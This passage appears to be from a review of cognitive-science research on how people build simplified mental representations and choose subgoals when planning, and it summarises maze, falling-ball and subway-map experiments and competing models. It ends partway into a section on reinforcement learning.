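The planner picks the new construal c′ that best balances later value against cost, where |c′ − c| counts only the obstacles added to the old construal c. An obstacle that matters for most of the journey gets a higher score than one that matters for two or three moves, so this version predicts how much attention an obstacle receives as well as whether it receives any. But keeping an obstacle in mind adds no cost once the planner has included it, which is an odd assumption if memory is limited.

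Ho and colleagues put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed them one at a time. The table gives the resulting rise in the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit. A larger rise means that the missing predictor mattered more. Where people had not yet moved, the model used the distance to the best route instead of the distance to the path taken.

| Mazes and measure | Without value-guided construal | Without the most important rival |
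|---|---|---|
| Original, awareness | 499 | 1,080 (distance to path taken) |
| Original, planned in advance, awareness at the end | 280 | 508 (distance to path taken) |
| Original, planned in advance, awareness after two steps | 204 | 244 (distance to best route) |
| Original, uncovering an obstacle | 292 | 163 (distance to best route) |
| Original, time spent looking | 175 | 113 (distance to bottleneck) |
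| Critical, memory accuracy | 112 | 6 (distance to path taken) |
| Critical, confidence | 179 | 9 (distance to centre) |
| Critical, awareness | 484 | 72 (distance to path taken) |
| Critical, uncovering an obstacle | 181 | 94 (overlap with expected path) |
| Critical, time spent looking | 249 | 38 (distance to centre) |

In the original mazes, distance from the route mattered more to people's awareness than the construal did. The researchers designed four critical mazes in which the model and its rivals, including distance, make different predictions. In these mazes, the construal mattered most on every measure, and the rivals added almost nothing to the prediction of memory accuracy. So the strongest evidence for the model comes from only four mazes.

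The model's fit also varies a good deal. With its noise settings adjusted separately for each measure, the model accounted for 87% of the variation between obstacles in memory accuracy on the critical mazes, but only 30% of that in looking time on the original ones. Evidently, people use something like the model's criterion of relevance, but other things also affect where they look.

### The same obstacle under different goals

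In the invented maze, someone going right needs to include wall A in their construal. If the goal is instead four squares straight above the start, nothing is in the way, and the best construal contains no obstacles, even though the wall is in the same place and just as conspicuous. Under this model, the details a construal leaves out therefore depend on the person's goal, whereas a faded copy of the scene would lack the same details whatever the goal.

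The experiments support this indirectly. Ho and colleagues did not compare two goals in a single layout, because the goal, starting point and obstacles all changed from one maze to the next. Their closest comparison was a perceptual control, in which people saw the same pattern for the same length of time but waited for a red dot instead of planning a route. The planners were especially accurate about the obstacles that affected the route. If memory depended only on the picture, the two groups' answers would have differed only by chance.

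*People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, gives a quick test for whether an obstacle is relevant, which is whether removing it would change the best route. This works in most layouts but can fail when two obstacles are redundant, because a detail's value depends on which other details are already in the construal. Suppose two walls block the same corridor, and a detour round either one avoids both. Removing one wall changes nothing because the other still blocks the way, so neither passes the test. But a planner who ignored both would get stuck. The model therefore includes one of the two, and since either will do, it gives each a probability of about one half.

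A construal is a poor guide to what a person knows, because someone who leaves the couch out of a plan still has the concept of a couch and can use it in the next plan. The model explains how people select from the concepts they already have, but not how they acquired them.

### Larger scenes and other units

The mazes were small and static. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* that earlier work on value-guided construal used simple settings like these for experimental control. They applied the model to real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Their introductory example is a driver who wants to overtake and should attend to the car in front and the car in the passing lane, but not to one parked at the roadside. The drivers in their tests were computer programs, so the work shows that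 researchers can compute construals for realistic scenes, but not yet that human drivers form them.

Banerjee and colleagues also kept the number of objects as the cost. Ho and colleagues defend this count as a description length, because it reflects the length of a program that builds the imagined maze from the given pieces. But the researchers chose those pieces when they drew each obstacle as a separate blue block. If every square were a separate piece, wall A would count as 4 instead of 1. If a person saw A and C as one long wall, the pair would count as 1 instead of 2. A theory of where concepts come from would have to explain why people divide the maze into these units.

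A follow-up paper, *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023), reports two experiments, with 377 and 294 adults, in which the units people planned with could change. According to Ho's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people made their way around blocks with notches in them, and could either treat each block as solid or take account of its notches. At first the notches were useless, so it was simplest to treat the blocks as solid. In later mazes the notches were short cuts, but people tended to keep ignoring them. Ho compares this to walking round a city building without considering the corridors that run through it.

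To explain this persistence, the researchers added a penalty for switching from one kind of representation to another. The first model has no such penalty, so earlier mazes don't affect how it represents later ones. With the penalty, what a person leaves out depends partly on what was worth leaving out before. People who have learned to leave out notches can still represent them, but an observer who saw only the later mazes might conclude that they can't.

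The count also omits other influences. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found that people tend to notice irrelevant obstacles next to relevant ones. In their own experiment, participants solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds and were faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the model's predictions. The researchers suggest that the layout may explain the faster times, since mazes with all the relevant obstacles on one side are easier. Even so, a poor match to the ideal construal evidently did little to hurt performance in mazes like these.

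### The missing test of capacity

Ho and colleagues did not vary people's capacity. They did not give anyone a second task during planning or compare people with better and worse memories. The time allowed before the first move rose from 5 seconds in the first experiment to 60 in the second, but the second experiment also hid the obstacles during the journey, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of time.

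These mazes are a poor place to look for limits in any case, because the predictions hardly depend on the penalty for thinking about an obstacle. In the invented maze with A and B, thinking about A alone is best at any penalty from just above zero to about 88 steps per obstacle. Forgetting an obstacle adds imaginary routes but removes no real ones, so the resulting plan either runs into something or is as good as any plan could be. The exception is a planner who chooses at random between equally short routes, only some of which are open. Because ignoring a relevant obstacle does so much damage to the plan and ignoring an irrelevant one does none, a person with ten times the memory should still think about A and ignore B. The choice between A and B therefore depends on the maze and the goal, much as the grouping of the big cats depended on the payoffs in the simulation by Genewein and colleagues.

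*Planning favors gist-level ensembles under higher visual working memory demand* (Ying, Mattar and Kiyonaga, 2026) has since connected planning with memory load, though in a task where people choose a path through a branching tree of values. Testing capacity in a maze would require details of moderate value. One could be a patch of mud that adds two steps to the walk unless the walker remembers to avoid it. If the effort of keeping each detail in mind is equivalent to one step, the mud belongs in the construal. If a second task raises that effort to three steps, the walker should forget the mud and still remember the wall.

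## How people find a simplification without searching all of them

Value-guided construal describes which simplification is best, but it doesn't work well as a description of thinking if people must score every construal to find it. Even for a maze with seven obstacles, scoring all 128 construals would take more effort than the simplification saves, and a maze with twenty obstacles has over a million.

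In *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, Ho suggests searching the construals in order of size, starting with no obstacles, then each obstacle alone, then each pair, and so on. If the best construal contains two of the seven obstacles, this search finds it after trying at most 29 of the 128 construals. But each one tried requires a plan, and a person who included every obstacle would need to plan only once.

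Stopping the search early can produce a worse simplification. In the invented maze with walls A and C, A blocks the direct route and C blocks the shorter way around it. Thinking about either wall alone takes extra effort and still leaves the planner stuck. A search that stops when adding one more obstacle doesn't help would therefore stop before including any.

People could instead learn from experience which details usually matter. Chen and colleagues object that these lessons don't carry over easily to new tasks, and that people can nonetheless plan in mazes they have never seen.

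### Adding obstacles while planning

Chen and colleagues' just-in-time model starts with very few details (in a maze, only the marker, the goal and the central walls) and adds more as needed in a loop of four steps, without comparing construals.

1. **Simulate.** The model plans a route through the maze as it currently represents it, and imagines the next move.
2. **Look ahead.** It checks the next square against the maze on the screen.
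3. **Encode.** If an obstacle covers that square, the model adds the obstacle to its construal and plans a new route from where the imagined marker stands.
4. **Forget.** Obstacles drop out of the construal at random, and an obstacle is more likely to be gone the longer ago the model added it.

To plan a route, the model explores the maze square by square. It chooses the next square n with a probability proportional to exp(−(α_d d(n) + α_h h(n))), where d(n) is the distance from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The weights α_d and α_h control how directly the search heads for the goal.

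In the maze with A and C, the model first simulates walking straight ahead and hits A. It adds A to its construal, plans a route round the lower end and hits C. It then adds C and plans a route round the top. After three rounds of planning, it has the same construal that value-guided construal would select, without ever evaluating the irrelevant obstacle B.

The two models sometimes make different predictions. Because the just-in-time model plans partly at random, it sometimes tries the upper end of A first and reaches the goal without encountering C. It therefore predicts that only some people will remember C, whereas value-guided construal predicts that nearly everyone will. The just-in-time model also includes an obstacle that changes the imagined path but not the final result, while value-guided construal leaves it out.

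### Tests against value-guided construal

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze experiments and ran new experiments in which people predicted where a falling ball would land. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and what people did or remembered.

| Task and measure | Just-in-time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Original mazes, uncovering obstacles with the mouse | 0.88 | 0.65 |
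| Critical mazes, uncovering obstacles with the mouse | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Critical mazes, memory | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Falling ball, memory | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Falling ball, obstacles chosen to separate the models, memory | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The mouse task favors the just-in-time model because the obstacles were hidden until people uncovered them. When people could see the whole maze, the models did almost equally well at predicting what people remembered.

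In the first ball experiment, 220 people saw a ball above obstacles and clicked ten times to show where it might land. On a third of the trials, they then had to tell an obstacle's true position from one shifted by 2% to 8% of the scene. The just-in-time model simulates the fall with some randomness in the starting position and the bounces, and adds an obstacle to its representation when the simulated ball comes close to it. Chen and colleagues also adapted value-guided construal to this task, scoring each construal by how well it reproduced the landing points predicted with every obstacle present. The two models' predictions were again very similar, with a correlation of 0.93.

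The second experiment, with 50 people, was designed to distinguish value-guided construal from the just-in-time model. People predicted which of five buckets on the floor the ball would fall into. Some obstacles were certain to be hit, but the ball would almost certainly have landed in the same bucket without them. Others had only about an even chance of being hit, but a hit would change the bucket. Value-guided construal predicts better memory for the second kind. The just-in-time model predicts better memory for the first, and people did remember those better. Chen and colleagues kept both models' settings from the earlier experiment, so they did not tune either model to this result.

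The result makes sense if people can't tell in advance which obstacles are irrelevant. To find out that an obstacle makes no difference, a person would have to imagine the fall with and without it, which requires thinking about it.

People might also remember these obstacles simply because they looked at them. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave another 100 people scenes with a teleporter, which moves the ball from an entrance to an exit. Swapping the entrance and exit changes the ball's path but hardly changes the picture. People picked the correct position for 69% of the obstacles that the ball would hit, and did no better than chance on the rest.

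The evidence for forgetting is weaker. In the ball task, the model fitted best with a forgetting rate of zero, so only the maze data support that step of the loop.

### When each method is more efficient

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods by running them as computer programs on 40 random mazes with five to ten obstacles each. They deducted points for the length of each program's route, the number of squares it explored while planning, and the number of obstacles in its construal, then varied the weights on the last two.

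The just-in-time program scored best under most weightings of computation and memory. Value-guided construal scored best only when there was no penalty for computation and little penalty for holding obstacles in mind. Planning once with every obstacle scored best when computation was penalized heavily and memory lightly, because the just-in-time program has to plan again each time it runs into an obstacle.

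The just-in-time program also used fewer obstacles on average than value-guided construal. In one maze, value-guided construal kept every obstacle while the just-in-time program kept about half. Value-guided construal has to include every wall that its plan might run into, because it assumes that the planner won't look at the maze again. The just-in-time program can leave a wall out until it matters, because the maze stays in view and serves as an external memory.

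This advantage depends on the task. The scenes were static except for one moving object, which could interact only with things close to it. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may search a mental image in the same way when there is nothing to look at, but they did not test this.

The efficiency result also may not apply to the version of the model that best fits human behaviour. In the efficiency comparison, the program favoured squares close to the goal, which keeps the search short. But in six of the nine fits to the human maze data, the best weight on distance to the goal was negative, which makes the search spread away from the goal and explore more squares.

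### Attention spreads to neighbouring obstacles

The just-in-time model assumes that people notice only the obstacles in their imagined path. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found that awareness of an obstacle also depends on where it is in relation to other obstacles. They reanalysed the first two maze experiments and ran a new one with 35 people.

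The researchers tested how well people's awareness of one obstacle could be predicted from their awareness of the other six, ranked by distance. In the first experiment, the two nearest obstacles had positive coefficients (0.26 and 0.29) and the two farthest had negative ones (both −0.13). People who noticed one obstacle therefore tended to notice those beside it and miss those far away. This pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the predictions of value-guided construal.

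They describe this as a spotlight of attention that spills over onto whatever is nearby. To add this spillover to value-guided construal, they averaged each obstacle's predicted probability with the mean probability of its neighbours within three squares. If a relevant obstacle with a probability of 0.9 and an irrelevant one with a probability of 0.1 are each other's only neighbours, both end up at 0.5. This version predicted people's awareness better than the original in all three experiments.

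The spillover may partly reflect where people imagined going, because a route that passes one obstacle often passes its neighbour too. The researchers did not compare their spotlight model with the just-in-time model, so this explanation remains possible.

The new experiment tested another feature of attention, people's ability to concentrate on the left or right half of what they see. Each maze had three obstacles on each side. In half of the mazes, the relevant obstacles were mostly on one side. People had six seconds to plan while looking at the centre of the screen, and then the obstacles disappeared. An eye tracker showed that people kept their eyes on the centre in most trials.

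People's awareness was closer to the ideal construal when the relevant obstacles were on one side of the maze, whether left or right. The researchers found the same effect in the two older experiments, but no consistent effect of dividing the maze into top and bottom. They suggest this reflects the layout of the visual brain, where points on either side of the vertical midline can be far apart even when they are close together on the screen.

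The spotlight improved predictions only in the mazes where relevant obstacles were on both sides. In the one-sided mazes, the original model fitted better. In three of the one-sided mazes, people, on average, paid attention to the wrong side.

Some people concentrated on one side whether or not it helped. People whose awareness was more one-sided in the mazes where this was useful also tended to be more one-sided in the others, with a correlation of 0.88. Part of this consistency may come from how people use the rating scale, since someone who gives only one or two high ratings per maze will often look one-sided.

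### Sticking with an old simplification

People can also avoid a search by reusing the last construal that worked. The drawback is functional fixedness, the tendency to overlook an unfamiliar use for a familiar object. In a problem Karl Duncker published in 1945, people get a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and have to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Ho explains in an article for SPSP that people know a box can be tacked to a wall, but they keep thinking of this one as a container.

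*Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* explains fixedness with a model that penalizes switching representations as well as representing details. In the model, a person who treated notched blocks as solid in one maze incurs the switching penalty if they take account of the notches in the next.

In the first experiment, people solved twelve training mazes and then eight test mazes. The type of training strongly affected what they did later (Ho reports a coefficient of −1.90, standard error 0.17). Their behaviour also changed over successive trials (0.11, standard error 0.02), with weaker evidence that this change depended on training (0.09, standard error 0.04). A model with both costs explained behaviour best, and the cost of detail also predicted reaction times.

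Whether it is rational to stick with the old construal depends on how far ahead a person looks. Suppose a notch saves three steps in every maze, keeping notches in mind takes effort equal to one step per maze, and switching takes effort equal to five steps. Switching then produces a net loss of three steps over one maze but a net gain of eleven over eight. Someone who considers only the current maze will never switch, even though switching would leave them better off by the third maze.

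The just-in-time loop could not correct this mistake. A planner who forgets a wall finds out when the imagined route runs into it, but one who treats a notched block as solid plans a route around the block and never reaches the notch. The loop therefore detects only construals that make the maze easier than it is.

A learned expectation could produce much the same behavior as the effort of switching. After twelve mazes in which notches were useless, a person has good reason to expect them to be useless in the thirteenth, and would ignore them even if switching took no effort. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling people that the notches are now useful. That should remove a mistaken expectation at once, but the effort of switching would remain.

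### Choosing how finely to observe

In the maze experiments, people decide which details matter for one plan. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, study a choice that people make while they are still learning how a task works: how finely to observe it. They propose that people judge a representation by what it will allow them to do later, and call this measure representational empowerment:

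R(z) = max over ρ of I(U; Z_T | Z_0 = z)

Here z is the learner's current representation, U is a sequence of changes to it, Z_T is the representation after T changes, and ρ is the probability of choosing each sequence. The measure is high when different changes reliably lead to different representations. Since researchers can't observe representations directly, Dai and colleagues replace Z_T with a list of the goals the learner can achieve. For a choice between two changes, the measure is one bit if each reliably makes a different goal achievable, and zero if both lead to the same goals.

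In their experiment, 70 people played an alchemy game in which changing the temperature, colour or weight of one flask could affect others. Players had to work out the rules and then use them to reach goals, such as bringing a flask to a certain weight. At each step they chose a coarse, medium or fine level of detail for observing the results. Finer observations distinguished more values but were noisier.

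People chose the medium level 43% of the time, the fine level 38% and the coarse level 19%. From the first task to the last, medium choices rose from 35% to 46% and coarse choices fell from 25% to 17%. Representational empowerment predicted these choices better than information gain did. Information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty as useful, even if it doesn't help the person reach a goal.

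People who used the medium level more also achieved more goals, but the correlation was only 0.24. The researchers found no reliable sign that a given person did better in the tasks where they used it more. The move away from coarse observation is evidence that people don't simply minimise mental effort. It is still compatible with resource-rational accounts, since a person who balanced effort against accuracy could also settle on the medium level.

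In simulations, Dai and colleagues' program chose fine observations 97% of the time when those were the most reliable. When coarse observations were the most reliable, the best level of detail depended on how many attempts the program had. With 1,000 attempts, it still chose fine observations 91% of the time, because it could average out the noise. With 20 attempts, it chose coarse observations 59% of the time.

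Calculating this measure exactly also requires a search, because it means considering every possible change and its results. That is feasible with three levels of detail. When there are too many possibilities to list, Dai and colleagues use an approximation that tests each proposed addition on a sample of goals.

### Separating habits of attention from the demands of the task

The same behaviour can come from a habit of attention or from what the task requires. Banerjee and colleagues developed a method for telling them apart, called attention-aware inverse planning, which infers from people's actions what they tend to ignore. It adds a bias, H(c), to the value of each construal:

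P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c) + H(c))

The bias can represent experience. A driver from North Dakota may have learned to watch for ice, while one from southern California may tend to ignore it. In a simple driving game, a simulated driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drove over one patch but avoided a more dangerous one. With a strong bias, the driver went over both and risked sliding into parked cars. Given the routes, the method finds the biases that make them most probable.

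The more common method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what people want by assuming that they see everything. Under that assumption, the driver's route would suggest a liking for ice. When Banerjee and colleagues applied the method to a simulated driver who often failed to notice ice, the inferred preferences did not reproduce the driver's behaviour. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but a driver simulated with the inferred preferences mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

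In tests on 1,000 simulated drivers, attention-aware inverse planning recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but did worse on parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers attended to parked cars almost regardless of their bias. Habits of attention are therefore easiest to detect where mistakes have minor consequences.

By this reasoning, the clearest evidence about the mind comes from cases where the task gives people no reason to prefer one construal to another. People in the ball experiment remembered obstacles that made no difference to the result, so usefulness can't explain their memory, but imagining the fall step by step can. People also tend to concentrate on one side of a maze even when it doesn't help, which points to how attention works. Fixedness is evidence of a limit only if it persists after people learn that the notches are useful.

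The preference for medium detail in the alchemy game is weaker evidence about the mind, because the experimenters made fine observations noisy. Even a learner with a perfect memory could have reason to avoid them when it had only a few attempts. Forgetting a wall like C is evidence of intermediate strength. It depends on planning one route at a time, but it also makes sense for anyone who can look at the maze again.

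## Dividing a task into subtasks

Besides leaving details out of a plan, people can make planning easier by choosing subgoals, which are places or situations to reach along the way. Someone walking from work to an unfamiliar post office might first plan a route to a café they know, and then a route from there to the post office. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023), which gives this example, proposes that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the route much longer.

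### Why subgoals save work

A planner with b options at each step has about b^d sequences of d steps to consider. With three options and ten steps, that is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A planner who knows a place halfway along the best route can use it as a subgoal and plan two five-step trips, considering only 2 × 3⁵ = 486 sequences. The size of the reduction depends on where the subgoal is.

| Subgoal | Length of route | Sequences to consider |
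|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 59,049 |
| On the best route, halfway | 10 | 486 |
| On the best route, two steps from the start | 10 | 6,570 |
| Off the route, seven steps from each end | 14 | 4,374 |
| Off the route, ten steps from each end | 20 | 118,098 |

A subgoal slightly off the route adds four steps to the walk but still cuts the search by more than 90%, while one far off the route doubles both the walk and the search.

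Adding more subgoals can reduce the planning work further. With a subgoal every two steps, the planner considers 5 × 3² = 45 sequences, and a trip twice as long would require 90, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the route instead of exponentially. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves that planning in stages can reduce growth in this way when a task meets certain conditions.

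The savings are often smaller, because many sequences lead to the same place and a planner with a good memory needs to consider each place only once. In a simulation from *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a subgoal reduced the number of grid squares a program searched from 49 to 26. These figures also leave out the work of finding the subgoal. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and Hershkowitz, 2018) studies ready-made routines for getting to particular places. It proves that finding the smallest set of routines that keeps planning within a given number of rounds of calculation is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

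### Balancing the route against the search

The 2023 model represents a task as a graph, in which points stand for states and lines join states that are one step apart. It has three nested levels. At the lowest level, a search algorithm looks for a route π from a state s to a subgoal z, which takes time t. The score for this part of the trip is the average of minus the route's length, |π|, minus the search time:

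R(s, z) = Σ P(π, t | s, z) [−|π| − t]

The middle level chooses which subgoals to visit and in what order. If Z is the set of available subgoals and g is the final goal, the value of being in state s is

V(s) = max over z in Z or z = g of [R(s, z) + V(z)]

with V(g) = 0. If each sequence considered takes one unit of time, heading straight for the goal in the ten-step example scores −59,059. Planning through the halfway point scores −496, and planning through the subgoal seven steps from each end scores −4,388.

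The top level selects the set of subgoals Z with the highest average value over the trips people make in that environment, weighted by how common each trip is. The same subgoals have to serve many trips, so a central train station is usually a better subgoal than a friend's house on the edge of town.

The formula counts a unit of search time as equal to a step of walking, a convenient assumption that isn't based on measurement. It also has no penalty for choosing among subgoals, and the planner can always ignore them and head straight for the goal. Adding a subgoal therefore never lowers the score, so the model can't predict how many subgoals people will use. When comparing the model with other theories, Correa and colleagues scored each state as if it were the only subgoal available.

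### Different searches favour different subgoals

The best subgoal depends on how the planner searches at the lowest level. Breadth-first search checks every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on, storing all of them. Iterative deepening follows one path at a time up to a depth limit, then starts again with a higher limit. It revisits states many times but stores only the current path. A random walk repeatedly moves to a random neighbouring state until it reaches the goal.

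On an open grid, a subgoal halfway to the goal speeds up breadth-first search and iterative deepening, but it slows a random walk, because the walk would otherwise often reach the goal without passing through the halfway point.

The differences also appear in a small town that researchers have used in experiments. It has ten locations, each with three neighbours, in two clusters joined by a single link. The two locations it connects are bottlenecks. In 2020, Correa and colleagues found that no location in this town was worth using as a subgoal for breadth-first search. With iterative deepening, the 2023 model ranks the two bottlenecks highest. One likely reason is that breadth-first search never visits a location twice, so subgoals can save little work in so small a town, while iterative deepening searches the same locations repeatedly.

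The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The graph of its possible states has several bottlenecks. In the 2020 paper, the best set of three subgoals for breadth-first search was one bottleneck and the two states beside it. The best set for a search guided by how much each state differs from the goal was three bottlenecks equally far apart.

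### Three other explanations

A simpler theory is that people choose bottlenecks and other central places without considering search. Betweenness centrality measures how often a state is on the shortest route between two others, which depends only on how the states are connected. In a row of five houses, the middle one is on the way for four of the six possible trips between the others, and the end houses are on the way for none.

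Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, propose that people divide a task in whatever way gives the most compact description of all its best solutions. Specifying one of k options takes log₂ k bits. Suppose each location has three neighbours, and ten different trips begin with the same four steps to a door. Describing those steps separately for each trip takes 10 × 4 × log₂ 3, or about 63 bits. Describing them once, as a routine for reaching the door, takes about 6 bits. The routine adds a fourth option at the start, so choosing it takes 2 bits per trip, or 20 bits for all ten. The total is then about 26 bits.

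A routine for reaching a corner nobody needs to visit would add options without shortening any descriptions. In a simulation with four rooms, a learning program with routines for reaching the doorways found short routes faster than one with no routines, and a program with routines for reaching corners was the slowest of the three. Solway and colleagues proved that the division that gives the shortest descriptions also minimises the geometric mean of the number of attempts a learner needs to find a solution by trial and error.

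*Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people infer hidden clusters of states from experience. The model assumes that states within a cluster have many links to each other and few to other clusters, that trips tend to start and end in the same cluster, and that states in a cluster give similar rewards. It uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable clusters, then plans a route between clusters before filling in the steps within each.

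Clustering can greatly reduce the work of planning. With a billion states and an ideal nine-level hierarchy, a planner can find its first few steps with about 19 units of time and memory instead of a billion. But the planner considers only one link between any two clusters, so it can miss a shortcut.

All of these theories can explain why people favour obvious bottlenecks. Solway and colleagues taught 40 people the layout of the ten-location town by drilling them on which locations were neighbours, then asked where they would put a bus stop. People chose each bottleneck first 4.4 times as often as each of the other locations. However, the bus could pick them up anywhere, so a central stop would shorten their trips even if they never planned in stages.

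Their other experiments are better evidence about planning. When ten people had to name any one location on a route, they usually named the bottleneck. Another 21 people were quicker to judge whether a bottleneck was on the route than whether other locations were. Thirty-five people solved Tower of Hanoi problems with two equally short solutions. Seventeen mostly chose the solution that crossed fewer boundaries between regions, and seven mostly chose the other.

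### Clusters without bottlenecks

Tomov and colleagues tested their theory on a subway map with no bottlenecks, just ten stations in a loop. During training, people repeatedly travelled from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7, with random trips in between. The model predicts that people will group the stations into three clusters that match these trips. People then had to travel from station 6 to station 1, which is five stops in either direction. Going through station 5 crosses one boundary between clusters, and going through station 7 crosses two. Fifty-eight of the 87 people set off towards station 5.

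The researchers then removed station 10, which made the route through station 7 one stop shorter. After similar training, 53 of 78 people still set off on the longer route, while people who had practised only random trips showed no reliable preference. Some people may not have learned the map, since they saw only the neighbouring stations. When the whole map stayed on the screen, 44% took the longer route after training designed to create misleading clusters, compared with about 24% after random trips.

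Betweenness can't explain the preference in the ten-station loop, because every station is equally central. Solway and colleagues' calculations can't either, because they treated all trips as equally common, although their general method allows some trips to be more common than others. Correa and colleagues' model also takes account of how common each trip is, so these results don't rule it out.

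Another result is harder for theories about planning efficiency to explain. When groups of neighbouring stations gave the same reward, 102 of 174 people later chose the route that crossed fewer boundaries between groups, even though the rewards did not affect which route was shorter. The preference was modest, though, and people could choose their destinations in many training trials, so the rewards may have affected which trips they practised.

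### A comparison on irregular maps

Correa and colleagues compared the theories on less regular maps. They first calculated each theory's predictions for all 11,117 connected graphs with eight states, then tested people on 30 of them. Of the 952 people who finished the experiment, the analysis included the 806 whose routes were efficient enough.

Each person learned one map by making 30 trips between icons arranged randomly in a circle. During a trip, they could see only the links from their current location, but the full map appeared between trips. The researchers added short trips to less-visited locations so that the most familiar places would not automatically be the ones the theories predicted.

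Participants then answered three kinds of question. For ten trips, they chose a location they would visit along the way (the implicit question). For the same trips, they chose a subgoal, or the goal itself if they would not use one (the explicit question). Finally, they chose one location they would like to be able to teleport to. The table shows how much better each theory predicted the answers than random choice did, measured by a likelihood-ratio statistic.

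| Theory | Explicit | Implicit | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | **5,598** | **4,666** | **307** |
| Search cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Search cost, breadth-first | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Compact description (Solway) | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Inferred clusters (Tomov) | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| How often people had visited each location | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
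| Search cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Betweenness predicted people's choices best, followed by the search-cost model with iterative deepening. These two make similar predictions on most maps, and Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like betweenness as a shortcut for estimating search costs. But calculating betweenness exactly requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of locations, so people would need a shortcut to calculate betweenness too.

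The comparison disadvantages the theories of Solway and Tomov. Both divide a map into regions, so the researchers had to decide how to turn the boundaries between regions into single subgoals. When a bottleneck is one location instead of a link between two, it is unclear which locations on the boundary should count as subgoals.

The answers are also self-reports, and people had read that setting subgoals might be helpful. But the answers were somewhat related to the routes people had taken earlier. When several routes were equally short, 75.4% of the routes people had taken passed through the location they later named as a subgoal, compared with 70.5% expected by chance.

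Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, tested the compact-description theory by having people write programs that produced sequences of actions. People reused parts of their programs more than the shortest description would require. This suggests that they like to reuse familiar routines even when doing so doesn't make a plan more compact.

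### Learned preference or cost of planning

People may favour central places simply because they have practised finding short routes. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained neural networks to find shortest routes on the same 30 maps. When several routes were equally short, the networks tended to choose those through locations with high betweenness, even though all of these routes had appeared equally often in training. Networks trained on random walks did not develop this preference.

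The networks had no penalty for planning, so a preference for central routes does not prove that a planner is minimising search effort. However, the networks only partly resemble people. Some could fill in the locations on a route in any order, but these did not start with the locations people choose as subgoals.

*Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs* (Binder, Mattar and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how planning effort affects the choice of subgoals. People chose which of two equally large sections of a virtual block tower to build. The researchers used a search program and another group's planning times to determine which section was harder to plan. People picked the easier one 73% of the time, after thinking for an average of 6.7 seconds, whereas the other group had needed 10.3 seconds to plan just one section. People can evidently estimate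 how hard a subgoal is to plan without planning it fully, which makes it more plausible that they choose subgoals on that basis. But the researchers asked them to pick the section that seemed easier to complete quickly, so this experiment doesn't show that they would do so unprompted.

In two further groups of 100, people chose between two sections of a tower and then had to finish the tower. The sections were about equally hard to plan, but one left a harder task for later. Models that included this later effort predicted people's choices better than a model that included only the effort for the next section, although they left much of the variation unexplained.

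Looking ahead matters in this task because people can't move a block once they have placed it. A badly chosen section can therefore make the rest of the tower impossible to build, whereas a bad subgoal on a map adds steps. In simulations, a program that considered only the next section reached a dead end on 68% of towers. Considering one more section reduced this to 17%, but the program then had to evaluate about 1,141 possible subgoals instead of 111.

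### What depends on the planner

The layout of a town determines where its bottlenecks are, but only some planners benefit from using a bottleneck as a subgoal. In the model of Correa and colleagues, if search took no time, a subgoal on the shortest route would score the same as no subgoal, and one off the route would score worse. Planners in this model therefore use subgoals because search takes time, and where they place them depends on the map, the usual trips and the search method.

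Memory could affect the choice of search method. In the ten-location town, a planner with plenty of memory could use breadth-first search, and subgoals would not help it. A planner with little memory might have to use iterative deepening, and would benefit from using the bottlenecks as subgoals.

Solway and colleagues' theory predicts that the benefit of subtasks depends less on memory. Routines for reaching doorways reduce the number of attempts a learner needs to solve a new task, so they would help even a learner that could remember every location.

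These experiments did not vary people's memory capacity, and Correa and colleagues could not tell which search method people used. Researchers could test the effect of memory by teaching people the ten-location town and then giving some of them a second memory task to do while they plan. If the extra load makes people switch from breadth-first search to iterative deepening, they should rely more on the bottlenecks, even though the map and the trips are the same.

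## Reusing learned rules and state groupings in new tasks

People apply what they have learned to things they have never used. A Brown University news release (2014) gives the example of an iPhone user who switches to an Android phone and wants to dim the screen. They will probably look for a "settings" icon and expect it to lead to a brightness slider. The same habit can mislead people, as when a tourist from a small town greets strangers on the streets of New York.

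### Learning when the right response depends on context

Models of trial-and-error learning usually keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward action a brings in situation s. After each attempt, the learner moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward r:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate η is between 0 and 1. If the estimate is 0.5 and η is 0.2, a reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.6.

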